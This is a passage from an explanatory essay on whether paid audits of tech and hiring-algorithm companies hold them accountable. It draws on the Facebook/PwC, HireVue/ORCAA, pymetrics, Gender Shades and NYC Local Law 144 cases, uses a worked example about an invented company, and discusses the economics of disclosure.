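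PwC's opinion was favourable again for the two years to February 2017. In late 2015, during that period, Facebook discovered that an app developer had sold data on millions of its users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, according to Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018). EPIC (2018), a privacy campaign group, put the number of people affected at 87 million. The public learned about the assessment only after the scandal broke. EPIC obtained a redacted copy through a freedom of information request.

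PwC may not have made an error by the standard it was using. The app gathered the data in 2014, when Facebook's rules still allowed this, and an auditor can find that current controls work without asking where old data went. *Audit clears Facebook despite Cambridge Analytica leaks* (Ortutay, 2018) reported that it was also unclear whether Facebook had told PwC about the sale. The released copy of the audit was so heavily redacted that outsiders couldn't tell whether PwC had missed the problem or had known about it and thought it irrelevant. Either way, the case closely fits Power's complaint, because PwC checked the procedures and found them satisfactory while a very large misuse of data remained unresolved.

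PwC had found a related weakness in 2013, when it tested Facebook's data-sharing partnerships with Microsoft and the maker of BlackBerry phones. It found only "limited evidence" that Facebook checked whether these partners followed its data policies, according to Engadget's *Facebook didn't check how phone makers handled the user data it shared* (2018). The version of PwC's report that the FTC released in June 2018 left this out, as TheWrap's *Facebook Failed to Monitor How Device Makers Accessed User Data* points out. The public learned of it that autumn from a letter Facebook had written to Senator Ron Wyden. Facebook called the finding an "exception" to a positive assessment and said it had since dealt with the issues. Wyden told reporters that "Facebook's own, handpicked auditors" had contradicted the company's assurances, according to Gizmodo.

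The finding makes it harder to dismiss PwC's work as pure show, because a hired auditor did notice that Facebook was not monitoring what outsiders did with its users' data. The FTC apparently had the finding from 2013, since Facebook had sent it the full confidential report along with the redacted version, so the failure in this case came after the auditor had done its job.

FTC staff also doubted the scope of later assessments. In emails that EPIC obtained later in 2018, they complained that the 2015 report did not show how Facebook had dealt with the effect of acquisitions on its privacy programme, and they raised a similar concern about the 2017 report. Facebook (2018) replied that its programme consisted of nine assertions and 61 controls, which applied to an acquired business to the extent that its technology became part of Facebook's products. The number of controls does not show how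 Facebook dealt with the effect of acquisitions.

### A stronger assessor, and a report few could read

In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty and accept a new order. The terms in the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) closely match the weaknesses of the earlier assessments:

| Earlier assessments | The 2019 order |
|---|---|
| Facebook chose the assessor | Facebook still chooses, but needs the consent of a committee of independent directors, as well as the FTC, to appoint or remove it |
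| PwC gave an opinion on an assertion by managers | No finding may rest primarily on what managers assert |
| PwC judged whether the controls were effective overall | The assessor must also identify gaps, list its evidence and explain why that evidence is enough |
| It was unclear whether PwC knew about Cambridge Analytica | Facebook must tell the assessor all material facts, and report any confirmed misuse by outsiders of 500 or more users' data within 30 days |

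In a summary of the order, the FTC told assessors to "look under the hood". The assessor must also meet the directors' committee every quarter without managers in the room, and keep its documents for five years. If the FTC asks for the documents, the assessor must hand them over within ten days and can't withhold them as confidential or as trade secrets.

The settlement still had weaknesses. The 30-day deadline starts only when Facebook has verified or confirmed an incident, so a slow investigation can delay the report. A dissenter at the FTC (2019) objected that the settlement, which made the company pay for disobeying the earlier order, gave its officers and directors immunity for failing to ensure that it obeyed.

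Facebook hired the consulting firm Protiviti as its new assessor. Protiviti's initial report, in July 2021, said that the foundations of an effective programme were in place but varied in maturity and completeness, and it identified "gaps and weaknesses". MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses* reports that Facebook and the FTC redacted the specifics, so the public could not learn what most of these were. A longer release, described in MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*, did not even show how many documents Protiviti had reviewed. In *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, Facebook's privacy chief, Protti (2021), presented the assessment as a new level of oversight that had improved almost every part of the company's approach to privacy.

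The assessor's findings became part of an FTC case in May 2023, although a reader in 2021 could reasonably have called the assessment more theatre. The FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of breaking the order. It said the number and seriousness of the gaps created "substantial risks to the public", and proposed to stop Meta from making money from young people's data. Meta called the FTC's approach baseless and said it had spent vast resources on an industry-leading privacy programme, as reported by Insurance Journal (2023).

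These were allegations, and the public again could not easily judge them. *Round Three FTC Proposes Further Restrictions on Meta's Privacy Practices* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2023) noted that the FTC had redacted its own document so heavily that readers could not tell which gaps the assessor had found. Even so, an assessor whom Meta had hired gave the regulator material to use against Meta. PwC's and Protiviti's reports were both heavily redacted, but the FTC had much more use for Protiviti's, so secrecy towards the public is a poor test of whether an audit is for show.

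### HireVue and the sentence it quoted

HireVue sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. In 2020 it commissioned an audit from ORCAA, the consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician known for criticizing harmful algorithms. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) gives the details.

ORCAA looked at one use of one product, a ready-made assessment for people starting their careers, including students. Candidates record answers to interview questions and play psychological games. Algorithms score the candidates on eight qualities, such as adaptability and teamwork, and rank them. The highest-ranked go on to an in-person interview, the lowest are rejected, and a human reviews the rest.

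HireVue chose this use, though ORCAA had encouraged it to pick one that would raise hard questions about fairness. ORCAA did not audit HireVue's custom assessments, some of which predict how well a candidate would do the job. It also warned that the audited use was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business.

ORCAA read HireVue's documents and interviewed its staff, a client, a researcher, and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. It then worked with HireVue to decide which concerns mattered most. ORCAA says it found that the algorithms gave the scores that trained human reviewers or psychological tests would have given, but it published no figures to support this. Agreement with human reviewers also doesn't show that the scores predict who will do well in the job.

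The audit did lead to changes. About 5 per cent of video answers contained too little for the software to score, so HireVue passed them to a human. Analysis prompted by the audit found that the rate differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue then had the algorithm score short answers too, which closed the gap. That solved the problem as ORCAA had defined it, but candidates also needed to know whether the algorithm scored those answers fairly.

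ORCAA's report lists 20 steps for HireVue to take in response to people's concerns. HireVue had completed or begun six of them before the audit and had finished four more since. The other ten were still in progress or only planned. ORCAA states near the end of the report that it relied on HireVue's account of this progress without checking it independently.

HireVue released the report in January 2021. *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live* (Appel, 2021), a notice on ORCAA's website, sent readers to HireVue to download it. One critic, whose article Low (2021) reposted, had to agree not to share the report in any way before he could download it. He therefore felt unable to quote the passages that would have supported his criticism, although HireVue could quote any part of the report.

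In a report about one use of HireVue's product, ORCAA wrote that "the assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". HireVue's press release inserted the company's name in square brackets, so that the finding was about "[HireVue] assessments". It also described the audited use as "representative", although ORCAA had said that it was not necessarily representative. HireVue's longer announcement, *Industry leadership*, quoted the favourable sentence in full, but readers can't tell from that sentence how little of the business ORCAA had examined.

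The same critic complained, mostly correctly, that ORCAA had not examined HireVue's most criticised products, those that analysed faces or predicted job performance. HireVue had stopped adding facial analysis to new assessments early in 2020 and was removing it from old ones, so it could announce the favourable audit and the end of its most criticised feature together. Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) cites the chief executive as saying that only about a fifth of HireVue's customers used its predictive scoring.

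Raji and colleagues cite HireVue as an example of how a company that controls publication can manipulate a consultant's work. ORCAA, the consultant, stated the limits of its audit fairly, but HireVue's public statements about it were misleading. ORCAA was also generous in concluding that commissioning a voluntary audit and acting on the results was evidence that HireVue "cares about issues of fairness". An auditor can observe that a company did these things, but the company might have done them to improve its reputation.

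### pymetrics and the published contract

The startup pymetrics also sold software for screening job applicants. Applicants played twelve short games, and the company's models identified those who played like the employer's best current staff. In 2020 pymetrics paid researchers at Northeastern University to audit the software. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the terms of the audit.

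The researchers knew that payment would raise doubts about their objectivity. They accepted it partly because counting only unpaid audits would exclude many auditors who lack other funding. Pymetrics paid the university the full amount as a grant before seeing the findings. The contract kept only source code, data and internal manuals confidential, and it let the researchers publish results that reflected badly on the company after giving it 30 days to fix any problems. Pymetrics could comment on drafts, but the researchers had the final say.

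The researchers who audited pymetrics posted their contract, budget and work plan online, along with an agreement barring the lead auditor from taking a job with a pymetrics competitor (Wilson, *Algorithm Audits*). Readers could therefore check the researchers' independence against the contract itself. The researchers redacted one section of the final report, on how pymetrics trains its models. In its place they put a notice explaining who asked for the cut and why, and directing readers to a less detailed version (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*).

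The researchers examined the narrow question of whether Pymetrics's software enforced the "four-fifths rule", which American regulators use to spot possible discrimination in hiring. Under this rule, if the best-performing group passes a test 50 per cent of the time, every other group should pass at least 40 per cent of the time. Pymetrics claimed that all its models met the rule before it released them.

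The auditors didn't tell pymetrics in advance how they would test this. They read the code, then tried to cheat the software by posing as a dishonest employer that supplied fake or one-sided data about its staff. In every attempt, the software either corrected the bias or stopped without producing a model. Some groups of players were also missing more game data than others, and pymetrics filled each gap with the typical player's result. Filling gaps this way could have hidden a bias, so the auditors repeated the fairness test with other methods. The model still passed at the cut-offs pymetrics normally used.

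The researchers also published a weakness. Nothing in the software stopped an employee from skipping the fairness test and releasing the model anyway. Pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second employee, which they judged reasonable protection. The researchers concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to a long list of limits.

Some of those limits matter a lot to applicants. The researchers agreed beforehand not to question pymetrics' choice of fairness rule, or to test combinations of race and sex. Suppose Tallis's hiring model gives these results:

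| Applicants | Number | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 50 |
| White women | 100 | 60 |
| Black men | 100 | 60 |
| Black women | 100 | 40 |

The model recommends 55 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women, and likewise 55 per cent of white applicants and 50 per cent of Black applicants. Both ratios are 0.91, so it passes the four-fifths rule on sex and on race. But it recommends Black women only two-thirds as often as white women or Black men, which would fail the rule if the rule covered combinations of sex and race. The pymetrics audit could not have found a fault like this.

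Pymetrics was interested in testing combinations, but wanted the restriction because it feared that choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard regulators had not set could lead to a legal dispute. The researchers also did not check whether the games measure anything useful for a job, which they said was beyond their expertise as computer scientists, but they encouraged pymetrics to publish its own studies on this.

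Four of the audit paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics. The researchers say these colleagues did not write or change the methods or results and had no part in writing the separate final report.

### Five warning signs

These cases suggest five signs that an audit may be only for show. The Facebook column covers PwC's work.

| Sign | Facebook | HireVue | pymetrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client chose the scope | Partly: the FTC set the subject, but Facebook wrote the criteria | Yes, though ORCAA asked for a hard case | Partly: both sides agreed on it, with some questions ruled out |
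| The standard was vague | Yes: "sufficient effectiveness" | Partly: a legal rule for bias, but little for the rest | No: a numerical rule |
| The auditor relied on management's word | Partly: PwC also tested controls | Yes, on whether HireVue had made the fixes | A little: the researchers assumed that the code and data were genuine |
| The company quoted selectively | The public version left out a bad finding | Yes | Little room to, because the auditors published everything except trade secrets |
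| Failure had no consequence | The FTC could act, but reopened the case only after a scandal | None beyond what HireVue chose to do | The auditors could publish a bad result |

A narrow scope is the easiest sign to spot that an audit is only for show, but it is weak evidence by itself because every audit has to leave something out. The pymetrics audit arguably asked a narrower question than ORCAA's, since it concerned a single rule, but the question was precise enough that pymetrics could have failed, and the researchers stated its limits prominently. A narrow scope becomes misleading when the company describes the result more broadly than the auditor did. Readers can often detect this by comparing what the auditor says it examined with what the company says passed.

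Auditors also rely on management to varying degrees. The Northeastern researchers had to trust that pymetrics had given them its real code and had picked most of its sample projects at random, as it said. They reduced the risk by watching an employee build and release a model. ORCAA could similarly have asked HireVue to demonstrate a few of its completed fixes.

A lack of consequences is the most serious sign, because it can make a good audit useless. PwC's specific, unfavourable 2013 finding about phone makers reached a regulator, but the public saw no result for five years. A vague standard does similar damage earlier, because if nobody has defined failure, a company can always argue that a bad finding is only an area for improvement. ORCAA told readers not to interpret its "areas of concern" as looming risks or as failures to meet an agreed standard. This was fair to HireVue, since few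 standards existed, but it also made it almost impossible for HireVue to fail the audit.

### What a weak audit can still do

Defenders of weak audits reply that such audits build skills and records that a stronger regulator can use later. The Facebook case partly supports this. The 2019 order corrected flaws in the earlier assessments so specifically that its drafters had probably learned from them, and by 2023 the FTC was citing a hired assessor's findings against the company. The Northeastern researchers likewise wanted their audit to be a model for regulators designing compulsory audits.

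But this benefit took years to arrive, and users' data was exposed to misuse in the meantime. The FTC might also have intervened sooner without the favourable reports, though nobody can know. The records were useful only because the FTC, a senator and a campaign group could obtain them. A private audit is no use to a future regulator if the company keeps the only full copy and later deletes it. So anyone defending a weak audit as a first step should want the auditor to keep its evidence and a public body to have the right to see it.

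Another objection is that the charge of theatre could be made against any audit, since every auditor has a limited scope and takes something on trust. If a critic takes a favourable result to show that the auditor was captured, and an unfavourable one to show that the company allowed some harmless criticism to look honest, then no audit could count as genuine, whatever the evidence.

The objection defeats that careless version of the critique, but another version sets a test that an audit can pass. The test is whether, before the results are known, someone can name a finding that would force the company to change something it would rather keep, and say who would enforce the change. If there is no such finding, the audit is for show, however hard the auditor works. At pymetrics, a successful attempt to cheat the software would have been such a finding, because the researchers could have published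 it after 30 days. It is uncertain whether HireVue's audit could have produced one, since ORCAA's contract is not public. The software changed after the audit, so the audit was not purely for show, but HireVue still used it for audit-washing by claiming more than ORCAA had found.

Many critics of weak audits want better ones. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* concludes from the early hiring audits that auditing won't produce accountability on its own, and proposes specific standards that regulators would enforce. Farley and Lansang (2025) are more hopeful, and argue that professional auditors could hold AI companies to account if governments required the audits and oversaw the auditors. Even then, someone would have to decide what each audit must test. If a law had required the pymetrics audit exactly as the researchers performed it, the auditors could have complied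 fully and still missed a model that disadvantaged Black women.

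## What does publishing audit findings achieve?

Anyone can point out what the pymetrics audit left untested, because the researchers published their contract, methods and a list of limits. One reason to publish audits is to let others catch an auditor's mistakes and omissions. There are at least four other reasons, and they require publishing different information.

### Who would use a published audit?

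Outsiders need more than an auditor's conclusions to check its work. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of PwC's monitoring work. The analysis found that PwC had missed several major violations and that confidentiality had kept researchers and campaign groups from checking the firm's work. To check it, they would have needed PwC's methods and at least some of its evidence.

Customers and investors mostly need the findings to decide where to spend or invest their money. Shares in the drug company SuperGen plunged after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revealed that the company had overstated how safe and effective its cancer drug was. Customers also need findings they can compare across companies. A business choosing between Tallis, the invented AI company, and a rival learns little from Tallis's 14 failures in 400 if the rival's auditor counted failures differently.

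People harmed by a system can use an auditor's findings to complain or sue. Repeated outside audits showed that Facebook was still discriminating in job and housing adverts after it had said it would stop. Someone who was never shown an advert could hardly have discovered this alone. A rejected job applicant also has to know that software made the decision, so a published audit helps them only if the employer admits to using the system.

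Publication may also encourage auditors to compete on accuracy instead of leniency. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors with public recognition for accuracy tended to be more accurate than others, particularly when they had conflicts of interest. Those auditors may have been better to begin with, but the public can't recognise accurate work that is kept confidential.

Finally, people have a moral claim to know about risks that others impose on them. If a company's model could endanger people who never agreed to the risk, they are owed the auditor's findings, even if they can do nothing about them. This argument holds even if few people read audits, but it covers only findings about danger, and it is weak where publishing a finding would increase the danger.

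### Why silence ought to be bad news

Some economists have argued that companies will publish their results even if no law requires it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, also in 1981, developed this idea, known as the unravelling argument. It assumes that customers can verify whatever a company publishes and that publishing costs nothing.

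Suppose auditors scored five AI companies out of 100, and customers pay more for a higher score. The scores are 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20. Customers know these scores but not which company got which.

| Scores of the silent companies | What customers expect of a silent company | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 80, 60, 40, 20 | 60 | The companies with 100 and 80 |
| 60, 40, 20 | 40 | The company with 60 |
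| 40, 20 | 30 | The company with 40 |
| 20 | 20 | Nobody |

If no company publishes its audit score, customers treat each one as average. The two best companies therefore publish theirs, which lowers the average for the rest. The best of the remaining companies then have the same reason to publish, and this continues until only one company hasn't. By then customers know every score, including that of the company that didn't publish.

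Real companies disclose much less than this. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews the explanations, which include the cost of disclosure and sellers' strategic reasons for keeping quiet. Another explanation is that people are too trusting of silence. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested this with 324 people in a laboratory game. One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it truthfully or said nothing. The other player then guessed the number. The guesser earned more when the guess was accurate, and the first player earned more when it was high.

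About 95 per cent of players with a 4 or 5 revealed it, but most players with a 2 hid it. Hiding a 2 worked in their favour because guessers tended to overestimate hidden numbers. Over 45 rounds, play reached the result that theory predicts only when players swapped roles and learned the true number after every round. Giving them general statistics about how often people hid each number did not produce that result. Customers of AI companies are more like the players who got no feedback, since they seldom find out what an unpublished audit contained.

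From October 2011, inspectors in Maricopa County, Arizona, asked restaurant managers before each routine inspection whether to post a letter grade online afterwards. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58 per cent of inspections led to a posted grade. Of the restaurants that declined, 49 per cent would have received an A. Among A-grade restaurants, the cleaner ones were less likely to take part. Bederson and colleagues think the best restaurants declined in order to stand out from merely good ones that were eager to show a grade.

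Restaurants that declined a grade in Maricopa County hid very little, because the county still posted their detailed inspection results and anyone could work out the grade. The stakes are higher when a company withholds an AI audit. Still, the restaurant example is a reason not to assume that every company that declines in advance to publish is hiding bad findings.

### When nobody knows that an audit took place

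Unravelling also requires customers to know that a company that publishes nothing is withholding a result. Asseyer and Weksler's *Certification Design with Common Values* points out that the argument assumes every seller knows its own quality. An AI company that has never been audited may not know. If companies can keep audits secret, customers can't tell a company that has no report from one that is hiding a bad report.

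The example can be extended with five unaudited companies. Their true scores are also 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20, but nobody knows them, including the companies. If the audited companies with 40 and 20 stay silent, the seven silent companies have an average true score of about 51 ((5 × 60 + 40 + 20) ÷ 7). The company with 40 gains 11 points by hiding its report, and the company with 20 gains 31. The company with 60 still does better by publishing, so the unravelling stops there.

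The public sees three reports with an average score of 80, although the average for all ten companies is 60. Nobody lied and customers were as sceptical as they should have been, but voluntary publication still produced only reports that were average or better. This hurts the unaudited companies, because customers lower their estimate of these companies from 60 to 51 to account for the two that are hiding something.

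Publishing a list of audits without their results would restart the unravelling. Customers would see that the companies that scored 40 and 20 had been audited and would expect a score of 30 from each, so the company with 40 would publish its score. The existence of an audit is the least sensitive fact a company can disclose about it, but in this example disclosing that fact is enough to reveal every score.

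A company that expects a bad result can still stay off the list by not having an audit. Jin and colleagues mention a theory that sellers may choose not to collect quality data so that nobody can demand it later. A list of audits therefore works best when customers insist on an audit or the law requires one.

### Three companies named in public

The classic evidence on publishing AI audits concerns software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female. In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. They needed no permission because any paying software developer could use the products. The products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The audit, *Gender Shades*, was published in February 2018 and named all three companies.

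Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the original audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos. This table gives the gap in error rates, in percentage points, between the groups each product served worst and best:

| Product | Named in *Gender Shades*? | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
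| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |

The named companies' error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The abstract gives these falls as percentages, which understates them. IBM's error rate fell the least, but still halved, to 17 per cent. Amazon misclassified 31.4 per cent of the darker-skinned women and Kairos 22.5 per cent, while neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men.

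The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that the named products improved, because the researchers used the same photographs both times and had not shared them with any company. IBM and Microsoft also referred to the audit when they announced their new versions.

It is harder to show that being named caused the improvement, because nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017. Their error rates on darker-skinned women in 2018 were within the range of the named companies' rates a year earlier, roughly 21 to 35 per cent. That is consistent with the unnamed companies having not improved, but Amazon could also have improved from, say, 45 per cent. The comparison covers only five companies, and nobody chose at random which ones to name. Kairos also knew about the audit, since its chief executive had responded to it publicly, which is why the researchers picked the company. Buolamwini was measuring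 the effect of her own earlier work, although a count of misclassified photographs leaves little room for favouritism. The audit probably sped up the fixes, but the figures for Amazon and Kairos can't show by how much.

The timing suggests that the threat of publicity had an effect before the study became public. The auditors sent the companies a version of the study without company names on 19 December 2017, and the *New York Times* reported on it 52 days later. By the public release, IBM already had results from an improved version of its system for the auditors to present.

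Publication also made it possible to check IBM's reply. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, far below the 16.97 per cent that Raji and Buolamwini measured. They found that IBM had counted only answers in which its software was at least 99 per cent confident. Because both figures are public, readers can decide which one matters.

### Restaurant grades and a disputed 20 per cent

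In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurant windows. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illnesses fell by about 20 per cent compared with the rest of California. The estimated fall in admissions was almost the same whether posting the cards was voluntary or compulsory, as the unravelling argument would predict.

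The finding became a standard example of successful disclosure. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades in the following years. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that somebody cited the fall in illness in 61 per cent of the debates it identified.

Ho and colleagues then extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26 and found a different explanation. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before grading began, and admissions in Los Angeles were falling from that peak anyway. When they applied the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect.

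In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their result but acknowledged that the fall in illness was statistically insignificant when they compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California. The original finding could still hold if the Los Angeles grades had also made food safer in neighbouring counties. But Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, seem right to question whether grading in one county could have cut illness by 20 per cent across the whole region at once.

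Some newer evidence favours grades. Salmonella infections in New York City fell by 5.3 per cent a year relative to the rest of the state in the five years after it began grading, compared with the five years before, according to Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018). But like the original Los Angeles study, this compares one city with its surroundings, so something else that happened in New York at the time could explain the fall.

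Ho and colleagues did not re-examine Jin and Leslie's other two findings, about inspection scores and customers. It is still plausible that publishing grades raised restaurants' scores and made diners pay attention, but doubtful that it kept people out of hospital. An AI company might likewise improve a published score without making its system much safer. The dispute is also a reason to let outsiders check published work. Nobody corrected an influential result for sixteen years, and Ho and colleagues could do so only because they could get the hospital records and knew the original method.

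### Auditors nobody invited

Buolamwini and Gebru had no contract with the companies they tested. Raji and colleagues argue that outsiders like them have uncovered some of the most striking harms from algorithms. The news organisation ProPublica, for example, showed that software for predicting reoffending was more likely to wrongly flag Black defendants than white defendants as likely to reoffend.

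These auditors choose their own questions, so a company can't steer them towards an easy one, and they have no client who can veto the report. Raji and colleagues add that a company's internal auditors tend to look at what worries its customers or regulators. The maker of a policing tool, for instance, listens to the police more than to the people they stop.

Outsiders can also show official testers what they are missing. NIST had tested face-recognition software for years without measuring how error rates differed between demographic groups. It measured those differences after *Gender Shades* was published, and found that some algorithms misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men.

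Audit work can be legally risky. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers studying its adverts, Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and the face-recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed groups that had investigated it. Raji and colleagues want accreditation to be open to journalists, law firms and public-interest groups as well as academics, with professional standards that help limit auditors' liability.

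Uninvited auditors don't have access to a company's unreleased models or internal records, so they can't replace embedded evaluators. But they are better placed to study the effects of a product already in use, and the company has less influence over what they report.

### What auditors say they want

*Who Audits the Auditors?*, by Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues (2022), surveyed 152 people working on or around algorithmic audits, of whom 56 had taken part in one. Some 82 per cent thought the law should require disclosure of audit results. Forty-two per cent of respondents wanted the full code, methods and outcomes disclosed, while 39 per cent wanted only the main figures.

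In practice, the auditors themselves were much more secretive. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, seven provided some documentation and only four linked to results. Several said client confidentiality agreements prevented them from sharing more. Sixteen of the 43 listed the ability to publish a report among the things they needed but didn't have.

Respondents also doubted that private advice was enough. Eighty per cent of the auditors had recommended changes that the audited organisation never made, and 89 per cent of respondents agreed that companies act on ethical problems with AI only under public pressure.

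The sample was small and mostly American. Auditors also stand to gain from laws that require audits, so their reports of their own work are better evidence than their policy preferences. The survey asked people to name the best auditors, and everyone named by several respondents had published at least one audit. This is consistent with publication building reputations, although respondents would have had difficulty judging audits they hadn't seen. Two of the researchers, Raji and Buolamwini, were among the auditors named.

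### Gamed, unread or refused

People who expect a published score to affect their business will try to improve it in the easiest way. Ho and colleagues cite a study that found report cards for heart surgery in the United States made patients worse off overall because hospitals became more selective about whom they treated. Phillip Leslie, who co-wrote the original study of restaurant grades, told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that health insurers might similarly chase the best grade even if the criteria were poor. Inspectors can also inflate scores. The Transparency Policy Project describes research by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego.

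The face-analysis companies seem to have made real improvements on the audited task by collecting more varied photographs. But NIST's later tests covered a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person, and still found large racial differences across the industry. To get more varied faces, IBM built a dataset from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them. Clearview advertised perfect accuracy for every demographic group under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union, but this did not address complaints about where it got its photographs.

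Companies may game an audit if they know the test questions, which is a good reason to keep the questions secret and change them between audits, but a poor reason to withhold the result. The auditor should also say which uses the result does not cover, so that journalists and rivals can challenge a company that cites it for those uses.

Publishing audit findings can work through a few attentive readers, even though most chatbot users will never open a forty-page report. Ho and colleagues cite a study in which report cards led patients to choose better nursing homes, but the effect was minimal. Raji and Buolamwini think it helped that the original audit named three competitors at once, since each could expect customers to compare it with the others. A single short figure in the same format for every company would make that comparison easier, though the figure would also be easier to game.

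The most serious practical objection is that companies may refuse access to anyone who intends to publish. If five companies would accept a confidential audit but only the three best would accept a public one, insisting on publication would leave the two most worrying companies unaudited. An auditor can respond by publishing the refusal, which removes some of the benefit of staying silent. For a dangerous system, though, a confidential audit that goes to a regulator may be better than publishing the company's refusal.

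### Publishing part of an audit, or publishing it later

A company and its auditor don't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Here is what the main compromises would allow:

| What the public gets | Can outsiders catch the auditor's errors? | Can customers and investors respond? | Can injured people use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that an audit took place | No | They can ask for the report | They know what to ask a court for |
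| Findings without terms | Rarely | Yes, but they may misjudge its scope | Yes |
| Findings and terms | Only gaps in scope or independence | Yes | Yes |
| Findings, terms and methods | Often, if they can repeat the test | Yes | Yes |
| Everything, a year later | Yes | Often too late | Yes, if they can still sue |

Publishing an audit's findings and terms, but not its evidence, is a reasonable minimum in most cases. That way, Tallis's customers would have learned that the safeguards failed in other languages, and whether Tallis could cut anything from the report. But this does little to show whether the auditor misread the evidence, so someone else with access to it should check the work.

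The FDA uses a similar compromise for medical devices. After it decides on a device, it publishes a summary of the device's safety and effectiveness, along with limited data, with confidential material removed. A summary is more acceptable to the public there because the FDA has read the full application and can refuse approval. Nobody has that role when a company volunteers for an AI audit and publishes a summary.

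Delayed publication can be unconditional, or it can depend on whether the problems get fixed. The PCAOB, which inspects American auditors, keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. This gives the firm a strong reason to fix them. But if Tallis's auditor worked under the same rule and Tallis repaired its safeguards in the eleventh month, customers would never learn that they had spent most of a year relying on safeguards that failed.

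The *Gender Shades* auditors instead gave companies advance notice, then published their findings regardless of how the companies responded. This also rewards a quick fix, because the company can announce it alongside the findings, as IBM did. It suits AI better than the accounting rule because customers learn about both the fault and the repair. The delay also has to be short. A year is a long time for a frontier model, and a report that arrives after customers have moved on to the next model mainly helps them judge the company's record.

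Raji and colleagues propose a register of audit reports, with at least a summary of each available to the public or to people who pass a vetting process. A complete register would include the audits that companies would rather not disclose, so customers could again treat a missing result as a warning. Auditors could start one by refusing any contract that kept an audit's existence secret. But a company that wanted secrecy could hire an auditor outside the register, so a voluntary register would probably miss the reports that readers most need.

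## What happened when the law made companies publish paid audits?

Some lawmakers have made publication compulsory instead of relying on a voluntary register. New York City requires it for software that screens job applicants, and the European Union requires it for the largest online platforms. Under both laws, the audited organisation still chooses and pays its auditor, so the results show how much publication can do when the client still pays. Neither law was introduced with a control group, and most of the evidence comes from people who read the published reports or looked for missing ones.

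### New York's impact ratio

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Under the law, employers and employment agencies may use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion in the city only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also post a summary of the results online and tell applicants about the tool.

The final rule from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023) defines an independent auditor as one capable of objective and impartial judgement. It excludes anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, and anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the tool's vendor or has a financial interest in either. The audit fee doesn't count as a financial interest, and the rule doesn't stop an auditor from taking a job with the vendor as soon as the audit ends.

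The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each group of applicants, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For the hiring model of Tallis, the invented AI company, the earlier figures give these ratios:

| Applicants | Number | Recommended | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 0.83 |
| White women | 100 | 60 | 60% | 1.00 |
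| Black men | 100 | 60 | 60% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.67 |

The ratio for Black women is 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67, which is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. New York requires auditors to test combinations of race and sex, which the pymetrics audit did not do.

The auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. Suppose eight Native American women had also applied and the model had recommended two of them. Their ratio would be 0.42, but the auditor could omit it because they were only 8 of 408 applicants. Omitting it is statistically defensible, since one more recommendation would raise the ratio to 0.63. But the rule regularly leaves the same small groups without a result.

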